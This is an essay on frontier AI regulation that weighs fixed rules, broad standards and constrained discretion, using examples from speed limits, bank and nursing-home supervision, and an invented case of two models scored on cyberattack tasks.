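From late 1995 until 1999, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and only required drivers to go at a reasonable speed. A police officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour but could not say what speed would have been legal. The Montana Supreme Court struck the law down in 1998 as too vague. The legislature then set a limit of 75 on interstate highways, which gave drivers a number they could use to show that an officer was wrong.

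AI developers had no numerical threshold to follow when the government restricted their models in June 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls those restrictions a de facto licensing scheme. ARI wants a rules-based law instead, with penalties that do not depend on "political whims". But it would also let the government restrict a model that poses "substantial risks to public safety". That is a standard rather than a fixed rule, so officials would still have to judge the danger, though the law would set the procedure they follow.

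Rules can also protect companies from unequal treatment. The AI Futures Project prefers uniform compute limits to judgments of risk in this respect, but a uniform limit can still hurt some companies more than others. Suppose one developer already uses 75 percent of its compute to serve customers and a rival uses 40 percent. Requiring both to use at least 70 percent would not affect the first, but would halve the compute the rival has left for everything else. A government could choose that number because it disliked the rival, but it would at least have to do so publicly, and it could not quietly relax the requirement for a company it favored.

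### Two models of a speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes a limit that a regulator would keep to without having to bind itself in advance. In the paper's model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may prove good or bad for society. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting, but it can never scale back down. It gives more weight to gains or less weight to harms than the public does, and it may know more than the regulator.

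The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm itself, using only its own information. It sets that path as a cap on the firm and adjusts the cap as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other penalty gives the public a better worst-case guarantee.

Their proof relies on the firm being less cautious than the public would want. Suppose that scaling up brings $10 billion if the technology is good and does $50 billion of harm if it is bad, and that the firm counts only a fifth of the harm. The public would want to stop once the probability of the bad case passed one in six, while the firm would stop only when it passed one in two. So if the firm stays below the cap because of something it has learned privately, the public would have wanted it to stop too, and the regulator does not need to find out why it slowed down.

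Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, this cap is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst-case guarantee. Time-consistent here means that the regulator could never later switch to a policy that did at least as well in every case and better in some. But this result does not solve the problem of the missing safeguards, because the firm in the model chooses only how far to scale and makes no earlier investment that a credible threat could encourage.

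Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume a single firm, a regulator that wants exactly what the public wants, a scale the regulator can measure, and a penalty nobody would risk. They leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. On any given day an auditor could easily check whether the firm was below the cap. But the regulator would move the cap as its beliefs changed, so if it raised the cap under pressure from developers, it could claim to have learned something. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind each change.

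Gan's paper on risk ceilings also compares how different limits perform when the productivity of safety research is unknown. In his scenario, development takes 30 months under a rule that gives capability research 7.7 percent of compute and safety research 25 percent. The usefulness of the safety research changes the risk but not the duration. If the safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared with full-speed development, because developers would spend longer operating dangerous models.

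A ceiling on monthly risk limits the risk but lets the delay vary. In the same scenario, the longest delay at any stage of development is 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A regulator enforcing a ceiling would therefore face heavy pressure to relent when safety research was going badly.

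Gan also tested both rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research might work. The compute shares reduced the probability of catastrophe in all ten cases, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of the ceiling ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction, because it tends to cause delays late in development, when operating the current model is most dangerous. The compute shares, which are easier to check, were therefore also more consistent. These results assume that developers obey the rules, and the figures again illustrate a scenario and are not estimates.

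One policy in the scenario could meet both a risk ceiling and a 12-month deadline, provided that safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Developers would put all their compute into safety research for a year and then follow their original development path a year late. By then total compute would have quadrupled, so capability research would need only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. An auditor could check this schedule fairly easily. But customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and a government seems unlikely to hold to that.

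### When judgment is worth its cost

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Officials who write a rule have to do the research before any case arises. With a standard they can postpone it, but somebody must then work out what the standard requires in every case. If writing a rule costs *F*, applying it costs *r* per case, and applying a standard costs *s* per case, the rule is cheaper when the number of cases *N* satisfies:

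*N* > *F* / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose a rule about cyberattack tests costs $9 million to research and write. Officials can then apply it for $100,000 a case, compared with $400,000 for a standard. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 30 cases, about a year's work for a frontier AI regulator. If new training methods make the rule useless after six months, it will have cost $10.5 million for 15 cases, while the standard would have cost $6 million. A rule is worthwhile for speed limits because highway officers apply the same limit millions of times. Frontier AI has few cases and changes quickly, and both favour standards.

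Kaplow also counted the costs to people who have to guess what a standard requires and may guess wrong. These costs are small when only five companies need lawyers, and they fall as more decisions are published.

Companies can also design around a rule. Chrysler gave its PT Cruiser, a small car, removable rear seats and a flat floor so that it would count as a light truck under American fuel-economy rules. This improved the average for the company's trucks. A developer could stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. An official applying a standard could treat that run like one that reached 10^26, but the developer could reasonably complain that nobody had told it where the line was.

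In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defends giving officials wide discretion, provided they also have strong powers to gather information. His model is bank supervision. Supervisors would read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. Depending on what they learned, they could give informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. The law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless they submitted to supervision.

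Wills thinks this would let a government build expertise and get early warning of danger without imposing rigid rules on risks that are still speculative. Developers would also have a reason to be open, because cooperative companies could expect lighter treatment. But two companies with equally dangerous models could be treated differently because one got on better with its supervisors, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from favouritism.

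He concedes that supervisors may act arbitrarily, defer to an industry that pays far more than the government, or obstruct useful inventions. His fuller article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve their aim, where supervision could work, and where the aim matters more than the risks of discretion. He believes frontier AI meets these conditions.

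When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them, and no rule set a deadline for them to act. Outsiders learned about the warnings only after the collapse, because supervisors' findings are confidential. Wills's supervisors would know a great deal about developers, so the law would need to require some record of their decisions not to act.

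### Defaults and explained departures

In 1997 the economists Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin described inflation targeting as constrained discretion. The central bank is free to choose its means, but it has a stated goal and a duty to explain itself when it departs from that goal. A published formula can make departures easier to see. One proposed by John Taylor in 1993 gives a benchmark for the American interest rate, with every quantity in percent:

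interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far the economy's production is above its normal level. If inflation is 4 percent and the gap is zero, the formula gives an interest rate of 7 percent. A central bank that chose 5 percent would have to explain the two-point difference. It might have good reasons, such as a banking crisis that the formula ignores, but it could not claim to have followed the formula.

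In 2015 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required the Federal Reserve to publish a formula for setting interest rates and explain departures from it. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that this would expose its decisions to political pressure, and the bill never became law. Her objection is reasonable, because officials may feel bound to follow a formula if every departure leads to a hostile hearing. AI has no comparable formula, but a capability threshold could serve as a default, with the body required to explain any departure from it.

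In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), the British legal scholar Julia Black argued that a broad principle can be quite predictable if the regulator and companies share an understanding of it. But the regulator has to punish some breaches or nobody will take the principle seriously. If it punishes companies for reasonable interpretations, they will demand detailed guidance, and the principle will turn back into a set of rules. Regulating by principles also depends on trust between the two sides, which it cannot create by itself.

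Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on broad principles, one of which told firms to conduct their business with integrity. The bank Northern Rock failed in 2007 under its supervision. The authority's own auditors found that supervisors had kept poor records of important meetings and had never given the bank a programme for reducing its risks. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The authority also had thousands of pages of detailed rules, so the principles were not solely to blame. The poor record-keeping was a separate fault that a simple rule could have prevented.

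*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with principles for frontier AI, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and add rules as knowledge grows. Developers would decide how to comply with the principles. Regulators would watch them closely, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and could correct bad practices. A few requirements are ready to become rules now, such as what information a developer must report about a model.

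The recommendation by Schuett and colleagues assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that large companies can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if someone disputes these assumptions. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, and acknowledge that this could count against either approach. A developer might interpret a principle to suit itself, but it might also obey the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose.

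The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finding the flaw in a safety case is probably easier than inventing the right safeguard, but it still requires people who understand the safeguards. Schuett and colleagues urge governments to recruit them quickly. Until that happens, the meaning of a principle would depend on what the developer's experts could persuade the regulator to accept.

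The AI Futures Project would go in roughly the opposite direction from Schuett and colleagues, starting with a pause or fixed compute shares, which need little preparation, and moving to judgments of risk once competent assessors exist. Schuett and colleagues mainly fear that early rules will be wrong, while the AI Futures Project fears that early officials will be incompetent or malicious. A government can partly satisfy both by considering how much damage a mistaken rule would do. It has little reason to delay rules about record-keeping, where a mistake wastes some staff time, but a mistaken rule about which training methods are safe could force every developer to copy the same error.

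### Nursing homes and polluting factories

*The Politics of Legalism* (1995), by the Australian social scientists John and Valerie Braithwaite, gives evidence against the intuition that inspectors agree more often when they have detailed rules. The Braithwaites and their colleagues studied nursing-home inspection in the United States, where inspectors applied more than 500 federal rules as well as state ones, and in Australia, which had replaced its detailed rules with 31 broad standards. The researchers had expected vague standards, such as one calling for a homelike environment, to produce inconsistent verdicts.

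In Australia, a second assessor rated 50 homes separately from the official team to measure consistency. The correlation between the two sets of overall scores was above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. The evidence from the United States came more from watching inspections and interviewing the people involved. Inspectors there could not keep hundreds of rules in mind, so each concentrated on a different few. An inspector who wanted to punish a home could almost always find a rule it had broken. The detailed rules thus gave inspectors more discretion and made that discretion harder to see.

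Nursing homes learned to satisfy the rules without helping residents. Staff could raise attendance figures for activities by wheeling in residents who slept through them. Australian inspectors made this harder by talking to residents and staff about whether the care was working.

The comparison is limited because the two countries differed in much besides the number of their rules, and there is no American figure to compare with the Australian correlation. It is also hard to apply to AI. Many Australian inspectors had been nurses and shared ideas about good care, while AI evaluators have no settled profession. Evaluators also cannot see whether a model would help cause a catastrophe next year the way a nurse can see whether a resident has bedsores. The study gives a good reason to avoid a 500-item checklist for developers, but a weaker one to trust officials to apply a broad standard like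 "acceptable risk".

The second study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), examines inspectors' freedom to choose which plants to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who also ran the audit-payment trial, conducted this experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. The regulator had too few staff to inspect plants as often as its rules required. The researchers arranged enough extra inspections to meet the required minimum at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants.

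Those plants received about twice as many inspections as the others. Inspectors found more violations and the regulator sent more warnings, but it imposed few additional heavy penalties. Slightly more plants complied with the limits, but average pollution did not clearly fall.

The researchers suspected that the extra visits achieved little because officials could not choose whom to inspect. They used the experiment's results to build a mathematical model of the regulator's choices. In the model, officials left to themselves would visit half of the plants less than once a year and the dirtiest ones up to ten times. The inspections they chose would reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number done at random. The experiment did not measure this difference directly, and the model assumes that officials were trying to reduce pollution. Officials also had poor information about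 which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped.

This useful discretion would have looked much like corruption to an outsider, because half of the plants almost never received an inspection. A critic could tell the difference only by knowing why officials suspected the other half.

For frontier AI, the Gujarat result supports letting officials decide which training runs, teams and safeguards to investigate. It gives much less support for letting them decide whether a model passes, because the pollution limits in Gujarat were fixed numbers. With only five developers, a regulator could also inspect each one regularly and still have staff left to follow up on its suspicions.

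### One invented case, decided three ways

Suppose a law treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least 50 percent of a set of 200 cyberattack tasks. Two developers submit models for release, and both would keep the weights and sell access through a chat service. Model A scores slightly above the threshold but has strong safeguards, while Model B scores slightly below it and has weak safeguards.

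| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks completed with safeguards off | 108 of 200 (54%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| Attack requests that got past the safeguards | 3 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Rule: refuse at 50% or more | Refused | Approved |
| Standard: approve if the risk is acceptable | Probably approved | Probably refused |
| Constrained discretion: 50% as a default | Approved as an explained exception | Refused, but only with published reasons |

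Under the rule, the regulator has to publish only the version it tested, the threshold, the scoring rule and the count. A second evaluator could then rescore Model A's results. If nine of the 108 successes turned out to be scoring mistakes, the model would have completed 99 tasks, or 49.5 percent, and the refusal would be indisputably wrong. But rescoring would not reveal the larger problem, that the rule allows the release of the model that is more useful to an attacker. An outsider could show this only by challenging the rule itself before whoever has the power to change it.

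Under the standard, the regulator can weigh the safeguards, but it has to publish much more, including whom it expects to misuse the model, how it tested the safeguards, and why 3 failures in 1,000 are acceptable when 40 are not. A critic might find that the testers tried only English requests, or that the regulator refused a similar model in the spring. Such findings could prove that the regulator's reasons were bad, but not that its decision was wrong, because it could still answer that the risk was acceptable.

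Under constrained discretion, the law would refuse Model A by default but let officials make an exception on published conditions. The conditions might require that the developer keep control of the weights and that the safeguards fail on fewer than 1 percent of attack requests, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. Model A's interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 percent, so it just qualifies. Officials would sign a statement explaining the exception, limit the approval to six months, and make a forecast, such as that outside testers paid to attack the safeguards will find no general way past them in that time.

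An outsider could then check the conditions as she would under a rule, question the reasons as she would under a standard, and return in six months to see whether the forecast was right. She could also look for patterns. Suppose two developers each request six exceptions, and officials grant five to the first and one to the second. If officials had granted six of the twelve requests at random, the first developer would have received five or more only about 4 percent of the time. Its safeguards may have been better, but officials would have to show that.

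The number of exceptions matters as well. If officials approve nine out of ten models above the threshold, they are no longer applying it, and developers will stop preparing for a refusal, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect them. A legislature could guard against this by limiting exceptions to, say, three a year, so that officials would have to save them for the best cases.

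### Judging officials before the results are in

A forum can judge a frontier AI regulator on its procedure, consistency, forecasts and explanations for departures, even without a clear instrument or a regular measure of success. Rules and discretion suit different parts of this work.

Officials should have very little discretion over procedure. They have no good reason to decide case by case whether to keep records, fix the scoring rule before a test or hear the developer's reply. Breaches of procedural rules are easy to prove, and a committee can act on them long before anyone knows whether the model was safe. But officials should have wide freedom to decide where to look for danger, as long as they record what made them suspicious.

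Consistency needs a separate test, because no two decisions are identical and officials can always point to a difference. An audit office could give a second panel ten old files with the developers' names removed. If the panel reached the opposite verdict in four of them, the outcome would depend heavily on who decides. Hiding the developers' identities would be difficult because there are so few of them, so some of the files would have to be invented.

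If officials make public forecasts, others can check whether they were right. An audit office could compare the predictions behind their approvals with what happened, much as a forum could test risk assessors' predictions about escapes. The office should choose some of the questions, because officials could otherwise forecast only what they were sure about.

A regulator could do well on all four measures and still fail. In 2016 Australian inspectors found that Oakden, a state-run home in Adelaide for older people with mental illness, met all 44 required outcomes. The next year South Australia's chief psychiatrist reported abuse and neglect there, and the state closed it. A second panel reading the same paperwork could make the same mistake. An AI regulator might follow its procedure perfectly while testing for the wrong danger, or forecast small failures accurately and large ones badly. It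 might also consistently apply a threshold that Congress had set too high.

A committee can therefore learn more from a bad record on these points than from a good one. If officials hide a departure from the rules or their forecasts keep failing, the committee has grounds to intervene without waiting for a disaster. If the record is good, the committee should next ask people who did not help design the regulator's tests what those tests left out.
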